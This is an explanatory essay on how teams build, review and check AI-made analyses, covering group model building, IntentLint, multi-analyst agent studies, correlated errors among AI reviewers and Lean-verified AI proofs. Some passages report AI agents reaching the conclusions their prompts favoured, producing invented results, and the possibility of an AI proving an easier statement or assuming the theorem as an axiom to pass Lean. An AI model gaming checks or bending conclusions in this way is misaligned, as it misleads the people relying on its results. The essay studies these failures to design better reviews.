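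Being able to change an artefact matters as much as being able to see it. Black cites Carlile's studies of product development, which found that the objects that worked best between departments were concrete ones that showed how people's work depended on one another's and that anyone involved could change. Black adds that changes must be quick and easy to make, and gives a long text document as an example where they aren't. A simulation that only its builder can edit has the same problem, and people can use it as what Black calls a "bludgeoning tool" to shut down discussion.

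An artefact's form also affects what people think about. Black describes a study by the anthropologist Jean Lave, in which a man with a good education in mathematics needed two thirds of three quarters of a cup of an ingredient. He tipped three quarters of a cup onto a cutting board, divided it into three and put one part back, rather than multiplying the fractions to get half a cup. With a calculator, he might well have multiplied. In the same way, a spreadsheet with a churn cell encourages people to argue about whether the number is 2% or 3%, while a diagram with arrows pointing at "cancellations" prompts them to ask why customers leave.

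### Building a simulation as a group

In group model building, the people who will use a simulation build it together, usually over several meetings. The method comes from system dynamics, which studies how feedback makes things grow, shrink or fluctuate. A facilitator begins by asking what the problem is and sketching a graph of how it changes over time. People name the causes in their own words, and the facilitator writes them up and joins them with arrows. If someone thinks an arrow is wrong, the facilitator changes it in front of everybody. A modeller then turns the arrows into equations that a computer can run.

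In a session on the subscriber forecast, the head of finance might mention that the support budget is a fixed share of revenue. The colleague in customer support might add that customers leave when they wait too long for help. Together these facts make a reinforcing loop, in which a change feeds back and grows. Fewer subscribers bring in less revenue, which pays for fewer support staff, so waits get longer and more subscribers leave. Somebody may object that fewer customers also make fewer calls, which shortens the waits. That is a balancing loop, which works against the original change. Neither manager's forecast included either loop, because both managers assumed that churn stays the same every month.

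The diagram cannot show which loop wins, but a simulation can once the group puts numbers on it. Suppose the members estimate that churn starts at 2% a month and, on balance, rises by 0.1 percentage points for every 100 subscribers lost. If S is the current number of subscribers:

churn = 0.02 + 0.001 × (10,000 − S) ÷ 100

subscribers next month = S × (1 − churn)

After 12 months the simulated company has 6,611 subscribers, and churn has reached about 5%. That is fewer subscribers than the 6,938 in the sales forecast, even though the simulation starts from finance's rate. The 0.1 is a guess, but everyone can see it and ask what happens if it is too high. Halving it leaves 7,292 subscribers, still about 550 fewer than finance expected.

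People can take part without working with equations. Black describes workshops in Las Vegas where a researcher, Stave, asked 83 people, including teachers, students and retirees, how to delay the date when the city's demand for water would exceed its supply. A simulation then showed how far each suggestion moved that date. Participants learned that cutting outdoor use saved much more water than cutting indoor use by the same amount, and they often revised their views. Stave reported that the discussion shifted from who was to blame to how the system worked.

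Practitioners had been running such sessions for more than 25 years when Black wrote about them in 2013, and much of the literature is their own accounts of good practice. Black acknowledges that the method does not consistently produce insights a group can act on.

### What a group loses if an AI draws first

Sessions like these take hours of experts' time, which is one reason to have an AI system draw the diagram. *Automating Group Model Building Sessions with LLM-Based Agents Acting as Domain Experts* describes a system in which agents also take the experts' places. Each expert agent searches its own collection of documents and proposes causes and links, and moderator agents assess the reasoning and combine the proposals into a diagram. Early results were coherent, but the comparison with human sessions is still under way. The developers intend the result as a preliminary diagram for modellers,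 not as a replacement for engaging with stakeholders.

Anything that is not in the documents, such as the billing fault, is lost. The group may also lose its own vocabulary. In an ordinary session, the participants' words become the labels on the diagram, and they watch their contributions change it. Black quotes two experienced facilitators, Richardson and Andersen, who wrote that "the person who holds the pen holds the power". If an AI system draws the first version, much of that power passes to whoever wrote the prompt.

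The AI's diagram will probably also look too good. Black advises facilitators to show bad drafts because people will want to correct them, whereas neat and complete work makes people think it is too late to object. Some facilitators open with a tiny simulation in the first 20 minutes, partly to explain what a simulation is. Richardson called these simulations "wronger than most", and much of their value comes from being wrong. An AI system could produce something equally crude, but someone would have to ask for it.

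The timing of AI suggestions also matters, according to *Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026). The paper cites controlled experiments in which people assessed a product's ease of use with suggestions from an AI assistant. Suggestions that the assistant volunteered led to confirmation bias, while those that came after people had done their own analysis helped them check it. Drawing a diagram is a different task, but these results are a reason to let the group draw first and then compare its diagram with the AI's.

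### Merging expert and AI diagrams

In *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*, Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues had experts, and then GPT-4o, diagram the causes of population change. The researchers wrote a short account of why birth rates fall and populations age. Experts turned it into a causal diagram over three group sessions and a workshop. The modelling team then gave the same account to GPT-4o and asked for a diagram. Some variables and arrows in GPT-4o's diagram were ambiguous and some loops did not close, so the team asked it to revise them or explain its reasoning.

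After merging the two diagrams, the team gave ChatGPT a library that included 28 journal articles and told it to recommend changes, each with a reason and a supporting passage. A panel of specialists then reviewed the result. The system dynamics experts recommended dividing the population into four age groups, because babies born today take years to become potential parents. This delay is basic to how populations change, but it was missing until the human review at the last step.

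Izadbakhsh and colleagues credit the experts with the detail on family and economic life, and the AI with loops about education, urbanisation and modernisation. But the account they gave the AI already named urbanisation and female education as causes of falling birth rates, so the AI may have developed what the researchers had written rather than noticed something they had missed. They also conclude that the merged diagram is better than people or AI could have produced alone, but they report no measurements to support this and tried the method on only one subject. The trial is a good model for the order of the steps, but it is weak evidence that merging improves the result.

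### How well can AI systems build simulations?

The evidence is better on what AI systems can do by themselves. An open-source project called sd-ai lets people connect different AI systems to the same modelling tools and test them. *How Well can AI Build SD Models?* reported the project's first results in 2025. The best of 11 AI systems, GPT-4.5, scored 92.9% on two skills: turning a description into a causal diagram and following instructions about what the diagram should contain.

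The tests have since become broader and harder. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports results for seven AI systems from Google and Anthropic. Some tests use made-up words for the variables, so that an AI system has to rely on the description rather than on what it knows about the world. Others describe a real situation and check whether the AI's version has every cause and link that experts consider essential. The table gives the lowest and highest scores.

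| Task | Diagrams | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a simple description into the right structure | 83–100% | 78–89% |
| Add new links without disturbing the rest | 63–100% | 44–89% |
| Include the causes and links experts consider essential | 0–33% | 33–67% |
| Follow instructions about size and content | 67–89% | 33–67% |
| Find and fix errors | – | 0–43% |

The scores for adding links matter most to a group that wants to revise a simulation by talking to an AI system. If the members ask it to add the effect of waiting times, it may also drop an existing link or add one that nobody requested, so they should compare the old and new versions in full instead of checking only for the new arrow. The scores for essential causes rest on just three tests each for diagrams and simulations, so 33% means one pass. They still fit the general pattern that the AI systems did well when the text stated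 the structure explicitly and badly when they had to work out what mattered. Metcalf and Schoenberg advise users to supply the variables and suspected loops themselves, which would mean the group still does much of the thinking.

The sd-ai project also has a discussion tool called Seldon, which explains simulations and suggests corrections. With Seldon, the AI systems identified between 71% and 100% of the planted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all seven of these tests but none of the seven that required it to repair a simulation. A group could reasonably use such a tool to find errors and have a person repair them. The AI systems scored lower on explaining why a simulation behaves as it does than on finding errors, with scores from 50% to 83%. To pass, an explanation had to include every expected fact, such as when one loop takes over from another.

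Newer AI systems may well do better. But no people took part in these tests, so even a perfect score would not show whether a group could understand and challenge the simulation. *Building and Learning with Models Using AI*, which introduced Seldon and the tool that builds simulations, argues that automation frees users to concentrate on whether a simulation is valid. An experienced modeller may well benefit, but the head of sales might not know what to question unless she has already argued about the arrows.

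### IntentLint: checking prompts against a team's rules

Most data analysts work in code, and a team cannot redraw a notebook on a whiteboard each time someone changes it. *IntentLint* (Feng, Zhao and Crisan, 2026) describes a tool that keeps a list of the team's rules beside a shared notebook and compares each new prompt with those rules before the AI system writes any code. The tool applies the idea of "linting", the programmers' term for automatic checks that flag suspicious code, to the prompts themselves.

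The researchers started with five analysts, aged 23 to 26, who each had more than three years' experience and regularly used AI tools. They gave each analyst a notebook containing 15 problems collected from 25 earlier papers, such as a silently overwritten variable or an unexplained data-cleaning step. The analysts considered each problem from the point of view of two imaginary colleagues. They said that AI-written changes were harder to deal with than a colleague's because they could not easily find out the intent behind them. One worried that "AI may assume humans always make the right decisions", whereas a colleague would suspect a mistake. The analysts also wanted the software to show facts first and keep them separate from its guesses.

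IntentLint works in several steps:

1. An analyst types a prompt. One agent reads it along with the notebook and checks whether any existing rule applies.
2. If a rule does apply, a second agent displays a warning with the reason and a suggested rewording. The analyst can accept the rewording, write another or carry on regardless.
3. Meanwhile, a third agent infers what the analyst is trying to do and proposes a new rule that captures it.
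4. The analyst edits, accepts or rejects the proposal. An accepted rule goes onto a board that the whole team shares, and later prompts from anyone have to pass it.

Each rule in IntentLint has a name, an author, a description and a severity level, from information to error. It also includes the condition that triggers it and the part of the notebook that prompted it. IntentLint comes with ten default rules, including one against vague references to data. For example, when a user asked for "correlation analysis of all the variables", IntentLint suggested specific variables and proposed a new rule for correlations. Members can switch off a rule without affecting their colleagues.

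This could have caught the dispute over churn. Suppose the head of finance asks for a forecast based on the 2025 accounts, and IntentLint proposes the rule "Calculate churn from the 2025 accounts". He adds "because last quarter is under dispute" and accepts the rule. When the head of sales later asks for a forecast from last quarter's cancellations, she gets a warning that shows his rule and his reason. They then find out that they disagree before either forecast reaches a slide.

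Feng and colleagues tested IntentLint with 16 people who had done collaborative data analysis. Each worked for 20 minutes with IntentLint and 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, on notebooks about house prices and staff turnover that already contained other people's work. The researchers measured what participants did and how they rated each tool.

| Measure | Copilot | IntentLint |
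|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for spotting errors and conflicts early (median, out of 7) | 2 | 7 |
| Careful thought about analytical reasoning (median, out of 7) | 4 | 5.5 |
| Edits to prompts, all participants | 40 | 75 |
| Direct edits to code, all participants | 33 | 18 |
| Usability score (average) | 68.75 | 77.08 |

Participants did not find IntentLint significantly more or less demanding than Copilot. They accepted 86 of the 157 rules it proposed. Two people independently judged 860 prompt-rule pairs from the study to check whether its warnings were appropriate. They agreed almost perfectly with each other. Their agreement with the software was good on average but varied by rule. Some false alarms occurred because analysts used the same variable name in unconnected parts of a notebook.

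Every participant worked alone, and the "colleagues" were comments and code that the researchers had put in the notebook. Nobody had to negotiate a rule with the person who wrote it, or keep working under a rule for months after it stopped making sense. The study also did not test whether the analyses were any better. The large difference in ratings for spotting conflicts is partly due to the design of the comparison, since IntentLint has a panel for warnings and participants had just watched a demonstration of it. The increase in prompt edits is more convincing because it measures what people did, although the tool's suggested rewordings would have encouraged those edits.

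Participants saw an average of 22 messages per session, or roughly one a minute. That may be tolerable in a short study, but people who got warnings at that rate every day could easily start to ignore them. Some participants rejected rules to avoid burdening their colleagues. Others rejected rules that described a one-off decision. This is a sensible way to keep the board short, but a later reader may need to know about a one-off decision, such as leaving out one faulty quarter, so a team using IntentLint would still need a decision record.

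### Tracing a summary back to what people said

Interviews are different because a team cannot rerun them with a new number. Suppose the company interviews 14 customers who left, and an AI system reports that they left because of the price. Wang and Kuang propose linking every AI-generated theme or summary to the exact quotes behind it, which they call quote-level traceability. A colleague who follows the links might find three quotes, two of them from customers who complained about being charged twice. Those two left because of the billing fault, and nobody could have spotted the error from the summary alone.

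Links to quotes let everyone argue over the same evidence, which is fairer than relying on whoever ran the AI system to report what it found. Counts also help, because "three of 14 customers" sounds much weaker than "customers". But links can only show what the AI system used. If one customer left because the website did not work with a screen reader, and the summary omits this, there is no link to follow. Wang and Kuang therefore also want the software to flag the material it left out and routinely raise outliers and competing interpretations, so that junior members don't have to be the ones to disagree. They have not yet built or tested such a tool, and they acknowledge a problem with it: an AI system that chooses which disagreements to show a team is already interpreting the data.

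Other tools are meant to combine what members know separately. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) describes two. KNIT turns members' contributions into shared artefacts as they work. Cognitive Bridge looks for misunderstandings on a shared whiteboard and creates objects to help different professions understand each other. Such tools mostly suit people working at the same time or on the same artefact. They help less when a team's discussion is scattered across message threads and some members consult private assistants.

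*Networked Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for scientists called Mycelium, which links findings from separate analyses in a shared graph, a network of connected information. One scientist expected certain genetic pathways to process a chemical, but found that they were not switching on. Alone, this was a negative result, but the graph connected it with colleagues' findings, where it became supporting evidence. The system eventually assembled an explanation that no single participant held, and one of the scientists used it to plan an experiment. This is an advantage over a folder of separate results, but somebody still has to learn the new explanation before the group can defend it.

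### Showing how finished an artefact is

A prototype that people can click through is easier to discuss than a paragraph describing it, and AI lets people without technical skills make one. Lunde, Bergvall and Mankevich studied AI-made prototypes at Toyota's research and innovation operation in *AI-Facilitated Boundary Objects Reconfiguring the Process of Collaborative Prototyping* (2025). They found that the prototypes worked as boundary objects and helped more people take part by supplying specialist knowledge. They also warn of risks in interpreting what the AI generates.

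One such risk is mistaking a demo for a nearly finished product. A working screen can hide invented data and untested code. It can also settle the direction of a project before anyone has asked what the users need. People could once judge how finished something was partly by how rough it looked, because polishing took too long to do for a guess. An agent can now turn a guess into a polished dashboard in minutes, so appearance is no longer much of a clue.

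The simplest remedy is to write the status on the artefact. A useful label is more specific than "draft", because different parts of an analysis may be at different stages. For the subscriber forecast, the label might be: "For discussion on 9 November. Arithmetic checked by hand. Churn rate is a placeholder. Do not use for budgeting." The label belongs on the chart itself, since people will copy the chart into their slides without the covering note.

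A team can also ask the agent to leave visible gaps. If the churn cell is blank, with "who knows this?" beside it, the people in the meeting have to fill it in, and the colleague from customer support has an obvious moment to mention the billing fault. If the cell already contains a plausible 2%, she may assume somebody has checked it. When an agent edits something a person has checked, the software should remove the "checked" label until a person looks at it again.

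## How well do groups find the errors in an AI-built analysis?

Suppose three people review the subscriber forecast, and each has a 40% chance of noticing a particular flaw, such as a month that the agent counted twice. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6³ = 21.6%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 78.4%. If they all take their opinion from the same AI summary, they either all find the flaw or all miss it, so the chance of finding it stays at 40%, the same as with one reviewer.

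Most real reviews fall somewhere in between:

| How the three people work | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| Each reads the forecast independently | 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% |
| Two rely on the same summary and the third reads the forecast | 1 − 0.6² = 64% |
| All read a summary that omits half the flaws, and each notices 80% of the rest | 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 49.6% |
| All adopt the summary's verdict | 40% |

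In the third case each person still finds 40% of the flaws (80% of half of them). But even a hundred reviewers together could not find more than 50%, because the summary they are reading doesn't show the other flaws. Having one person check the forecast itself would help more than adding any number of people who read only the summary.

### Spreadsheet inspections

A 40% chance of catching an error is realistic. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) reports that individual software inspectors catch about 40% of defects, and that people with little training catch about 40% to 60% of the errors that researchers plant in spreadsheets. All of this research is about work that people built years before generative AI, but it is still a fair guide to how well people read formulas, and an agent may well deliver its forecast as a spreadsheet.

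The most useful experiment compared the same people alone and in groups. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. They inspected it alone and then met in 20 groups of three to inspect it again. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups reported 83%. However, the meetings only pooled errors that members had already found alone, and one group omitted an error that one of its members had found.

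The improvement therefore came from having three separate readings. If the students had missed errors independently, three who each found 63% of them would together have found 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. The actual figure was 12 points lower, probably because some errors were hard for everybody. Pooling helped most with these difficult errors, which a single reader was likely to miss.

The students were also overconfident when they inspected alone, so anyone's assurance that they have checked an analysis and found no problems is weak evidence. Experts need a second reader too. In an earlier experiment that Panko describes, certified accountants found only slightly more errors than other people, and experienced spreadsheet developers worked faster but found almost exactly the same share.

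Studies of real software inspections found that people catch fewer errors when they go faster or have too much code to inspect at once. Panko made the students spend a full 45 minutes checking a simple spreadsheet, but few managers spend that long on a forecast that an agent produced in ten minutes.

### Polished drafts and honest labels

A reviewer's chance of noticing a flaw also depends on how finished the work looks. In an experiment reported in August 2026, the teamwork software company Atlassian asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws. It would create a self-help website but had no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in requests.

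Some people read an unpolished draft, and others read a version in which AI had tidied the wording and layout. Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback and 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft highly finalised. Yet they spent 62% more time on the review, which suggests that hours spent don't prove a review was careful.

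A third group read the polished version with the words "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. Of this group, 21% thought it highly finalised, compared with 37% without the label, and people were as willing to criticise it as they were the rough draft. Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely cancels the effect of the polish. That may be right, but the company gives no separate figures for how many flaws this group found, and the request for feedback may explain some of the difference.

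Atlassian also gives only relative changes in how many people spotted each flaw. A fall of 22% could mean from 50% of reviewers to 39%, or from 10% to about 8%. Managers and people over 45 were largely unaffected by the polish. The experiment tested AI's effect on the look of a proposal, not people's ability to check an analysis that AI had built. Checking such an analysis would usually be harder.

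Calling a draft early costs its author little. Reviewers were slightly more likely to credit the author with high effort when they saw the label (69%, compared with 64%). Admitting to the use of AI costs much more. In another experiment, which ran in March and April 2026, Atlassian had 961 US workers assess the same email summarising a business proposal. When a note disclosed that the sender had used AI, they rated the sender "10x lazier" and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the person for a prominent project. (The ratio is probably so large because few people call a colleague lazy without a reason.)

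Senders who said they had used AI to support the team and the client did better than those who said it saved them time. Both groups did worse than senders who never mentioned AI. The penalty for seeming lazy almost disappeared among participants whose own workplaces celebrated AI use, though such workplaces probably differ in many other ways.

If a team relies on people to volunteer that they used AI, those who are honest will be worse off and the record will have gaps. Guan and Rieh worry that when people cannot tell how a colleague used AI, they will either recheck work they would normally trust or accept it without the usual argument. It would be better for software to record the AI systems involved in every analysis, so that people don't have to disclose them.

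### Groups judging AI advice

Discussion can make people more likely to follow a machine when it is wrong. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several US states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

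| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the program when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Followed the program when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Correct predictions overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, because the groups gained about as much from good advice as they lost from bad advice. The chat logs suggest some reasons why groups relied on the program. Its prediction was the first message in every chat, and many groups began by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Some also used it to settle arguments, as when one member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

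*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found that groups were harder to mislead than individuals. Twenty-two students worked alone and six groups of four worked together on 19 logic puzzles. The researchers had written the mock AI's answers in advance, 13 of them right and six wrong. Groups' final answers were correct on 75% to 79% of the puzzles, compared with 69% for individuals, and groups were less likely to drop a correct answer because of wrong advice.

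Two differences between the studies may explain the conflict. First, Natali and colleagues had every student write down an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas Chiang and colleagues' participants saw the prediction alongside the case. Second, a student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can prove a prediction about reoffending. A forecast contains both kinds of question. A colleague can prove that a formula counts January twice but not that churn will be 2% next year, so the group is more likely to fall back on the agent's churn figure.

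It is less clear whether a group should talk before it sees the AI's answer. In Natali and colleagues' study, groups that did so were better at resisting wrong advice, but they also rejected more good advice and scored slightly lower overall (75%, compared with 79%). They had one minute to consider the AI's answer, while the other groups had two minutes to discuss it, so the order may not explain the difference. With six groups in total, the difference could also be due to chance.

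People working alone often miss AI errors, so groups have a low baseline to beat. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which people could consult a chatbot while solving reasoning puzzles. When the chatbot was wrong, those who had opened the chat followed its answer about 80% of the time.

An AI system can also influence a group without giving a verdict. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024), 20 teams of three or four people worked on a difficult puzzle with a voice assistant that gave either helpful or misleading information. The assistant changed what the teams talked about, and they picked up its vocabulary, including words that had little to do with the task. If a review meeting opens with an agent's list of "key risks", the members may discuss only those risks and miss the ones the agent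 left out.

People also give way to one another. *Better Together?* (2024) describes a group of novices discussing a public AI system, in which one member changed their decision for the sake of harmony and another followed. It suggests that the group may have lacked someone assigned to argue the opposite. This interpretation rests on one discussion, and the remedy was not tested, but assigning that role would take little effort.

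None of these studies had people search for errors in something AI had built. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) comes closer. It logged who made and who caught each error while one person and a team of AI agents ran three real X-ray experiments. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialist agents introduced.

Some of those catches mattered a great deal. The person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one structure in the sample and away from another, which led the agents to find and correct a bias in their data collection. The agents also helped the person, for example when the lead agent noticed that the person had given it the wrong data folder. The percentages may make both the person and the agents look better at catching errors than they were, because a log of caught errors leaves out any that nobody noticed.

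### Giving many analysts the same question

Careful reviewers could check every line of a forecast and still not learn how much its conclusion depends on choices that another competent analyst would have made differently. A team can find this out by giving several analysts the same data and question, having them work independently, and comparing their answers.

The first studies to give many analysts the same dataset used teams of people. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues reported results from 73 teams that tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *Many AI Analysts, One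 Dataset* attributes such disagreements to the combined effect of many reasonable decisions, not to error or lack of expertise. But these projects take months or years to organise, which is too long for a company that wants to check a budget.

Agents make the method more practical. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* used them to produce 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the one about referees. A separate AI auditor rejected analyses with invented results or other clear faults. The 67% that passed still gave conflicting results, and on one question they differed even on the direction of the effect.

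The agents' instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers encouraged agents to search aggressively for supportive results, the share that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than when the researchers described the hypothesis as implausible. Calling it plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect. A manager who accidentally reveals an opinion therefore probably does less harm than one who keeps asking for new versions of an analysis until the number looks right.

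In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents 20 times each on the immigration question. Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried almost three times as many variations as Codex. The weak point was the step from estimates to conclusion. When prompted to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates were essentially unchanged. In most cases, it had left out the rule for deciding whether the estimates supported the hypothesis.

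A team can protect itself by writing that rule before it sees any results. For the subscriber forecast, the rule might be to budget on the lower figure if more than half the analyses forecast revenue below £370,000 in month 12.

Suppose the company gives the files and the question to ten agents without mentioning either manager's opinion. Their answers fall into four groups, because they differ on churn and on whether to expect new subscribers:

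| Subscribers after 12 months | Nobody new subscribes | 100 people subscribe each month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% churn | 7,847 | 8,924 |
| 3% churn | 6,938 | 7,959 |

The heads of finance and sales have been arguing about the churn rate, but the assumption about new subscribers affects the forecast more. Changing that assumption moves the forecast by more than 1,000 subscribers, compared with between 900 and 1,000 for the churn rate.

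The causes of disagreement are harder to see in real analyses, so the team should fix one choice at a time and run the agents again. If the agents all use 2% for churn and their answers still differ almost as much, churn was not the main cause. A similar test works on a finished specification. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* gave agents the written method of one human team from the referee study, and their estimates clustered around that team's original result. A wide scatter would have meant that the document left out important choices.

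Alizadeh and colleagues found gaps of this kind in a published paper. Their agents reproduced all of its results using the original code, except for one apparent misprint. Without the code, the agents usually reached the same conclusions but seldom the same numbers, partly because the paper and its supplement did not explain four choices about preparing the data.

The number of agents that agree is not a probability, since seven out of ten might choose 2% only because the accounts are the first file in the folder. A prepared checklist of choices will also miss some. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an attempt to sort AI analysts' choices into a fixed list of types. About a third of the 1,120 choices did not fit, and the paper also mentions a case where an unlisted choice changed the conclusion. A team should keep every run, including the ones it dislikes, because *The Agentic Garden of Forking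 Paths* warns that agents make it much easier to pick a convenient analysis and much harder for others to notice.

Nor will any number of agents turn up the billing fault, which is not in any of the files.

### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer can quickly compare every number in a report with the log. The AI auditor in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* had access to each agent's full working record. It rejected 57% of the analyses by agents with the most aggressive instructions, compared with 23% of those by agents with neutral instructions. It was good at finding work that broke the rules, but it could not settle the disagreements among the analyses that passed.

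*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of AI-written work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. When the AI system that had written the work reviewed it twice, each time in a fresh session, it found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by another developer's system raised the share to 56.7%.

The advantage of pairing two different AI systems may have come from the outside system, GPT-5.4, being a better reviewer rather than a different one, because the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A cheaper outside system was no better than the original. Song could not verify all the records of the same-system reviews, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

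Adding more AI reviewers brings less than one would expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI systems from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. A standard formula converts the overlap in their errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

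k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Since the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ φ, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The pairs were small language puzzles on which people often disagree, so the figure of 2.2 may not apply to reviewing a forecast.

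The underlying problem of overlapping errors seems widespread, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between AI systems from the same developer and between more accurate systems, so the problem may not go away as AI improves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found overlapping errors between two different kinds of AI judge.

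Shared mistakes are dangerous in a review because disagreement is what normally prompts people to look again. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if AI systems consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect. If the agent that built the forecast and the three AI systems that reviewed it all treat leaving out new subscribers as normal, none of the four will report the omission to the team.

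*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments in which participants did better with advice from a small panel of AI systems than from a single one, but larger panels brought no further gain. When the panel largely agreed, people relied on it too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused. Summarising reviews as "all reviewers approved" could therefore do more harm than showing them separately, especially if the summary leaves out a lone objection.

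For the subscriber forecast, an AI reviewer should look for errors that can be found from the files alone, such as a duplicated month, a rate typed into nine formulas or a total that does not match the log. People should spend their time checking whether the files describe the company's customers correctly.

### A review procedure

Software teams have had a good basic procedure since 1976, when Michael Fagan described one in which people hear an introduction, inspect the code alone, meet to compare findings and then report them. With some changes for AI-built work, the review of the subscriber forecast might go like this:

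1. The head of finance takes ten minutes to explain what the forecast is for, without defending its result. The forecast carries its status label.
2. Each reviewer reads the forecast itself, alone, for 45 minutes and writes down every suspected flaw. Nobody looks at an AI summary or a colleague's notes.
3. Everyone covers the assumptions that could change the decision. Each person also examines one part closely, so that finance takes the revenue formulas, sales the cancellations, and customer support the reasons people leave.
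4. An AI system other than the one that built the forecast reviews it in a fresh session. The reviewers see its findings after they have handed in their own.
5. At the meeting, somebody reads out all the suspected flaws before anyone discusses them. The group decides which are real and how serious they are, and leaves the repairs for later. A flaw comes off the list only with a written reason, so that the group cannot lose one by accident.

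If everyone agrees that the forecast is sound, the group can assign one member to argue that it is not. Effective challenge also requires reviewers to have enough standing to get the forecast changed.

If a group assigns parts of the analysis so that only one person reads each, the chance of finding a flaw in a given part falls from 78.4% to 40%, unless being the only reader makes that person much more careful. Two readers would bring it back up to 64%, so everyone should read the main assumptions. But some flaws are visible to only one person. For the billing fault, having customer support in the group matters far more than whether the group has three members or six.

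Separate lists also let the group estimate how many flaws it has missed. Suppose a finance reviewer finds six flaws and a sales reviewer finds five, with three on both lists. The sales reviewer found half of the flaws on the finance list, so she probably found about half of all the flaws, which would make the total about ten. Together they have found eight, so this estimate leaves about two. The real number of missed flaws is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one of them to see is likely to be hard for the other.

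The procedure draws on experiments with students, spreadsheets, puzzles and AI systems, and its parts may not work as well when combined on a real forecast. It would take three people about two hours each, which is far too long for a chart in a weekly update but reasonable when the answer determines whether the company holds back £325,000.

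## Does a machine-checked result still need people who understand it?

Human and AI reviewers both miss errors, and a careful procedure only reduces how many they miss. Mathematicians have a much stronger check, because they can write a proof as computer code and have a program called a proof assistant test every step. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of proofs, many written in Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. If people can safely rely on any AI-built analysis without understanding it, these proofs should be the clearest case.

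### What Lean verifies

When an AI system writes the proof, a full check has four steps:

1. Somebody writes the theorem's statement in Lean. They take definitions from Mathlib, a large library that human experts have checked, and add any that it lacks.
2. The AI system writes a proof, which Lean expands into a long chain of very small steps.
3. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, tests whether each step follows from what came before. A single bad step is enough for it to reject the proof.
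4. A separate tool, Comparator, confirms that the AI proved the statement people supplied and used only the axioms they permitted. (An axiom is something a proof may assume.)

Without the last step, an AI system could prove an easier statement, or add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Comparator's page on Reservoir, a site that lists Lean software, also describes what users have to trust, mainly Lean's kernel and the sandbox that isolates the AI's code. The kernel has had at least one bug that could have let it accept a false proof. Users can guard against this by running a second, independent kernel, so that a false proof would have to pass both.

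*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI system can follow to check their own papers. Larger proofs need more powerful computers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes how Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

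### What people still have to read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

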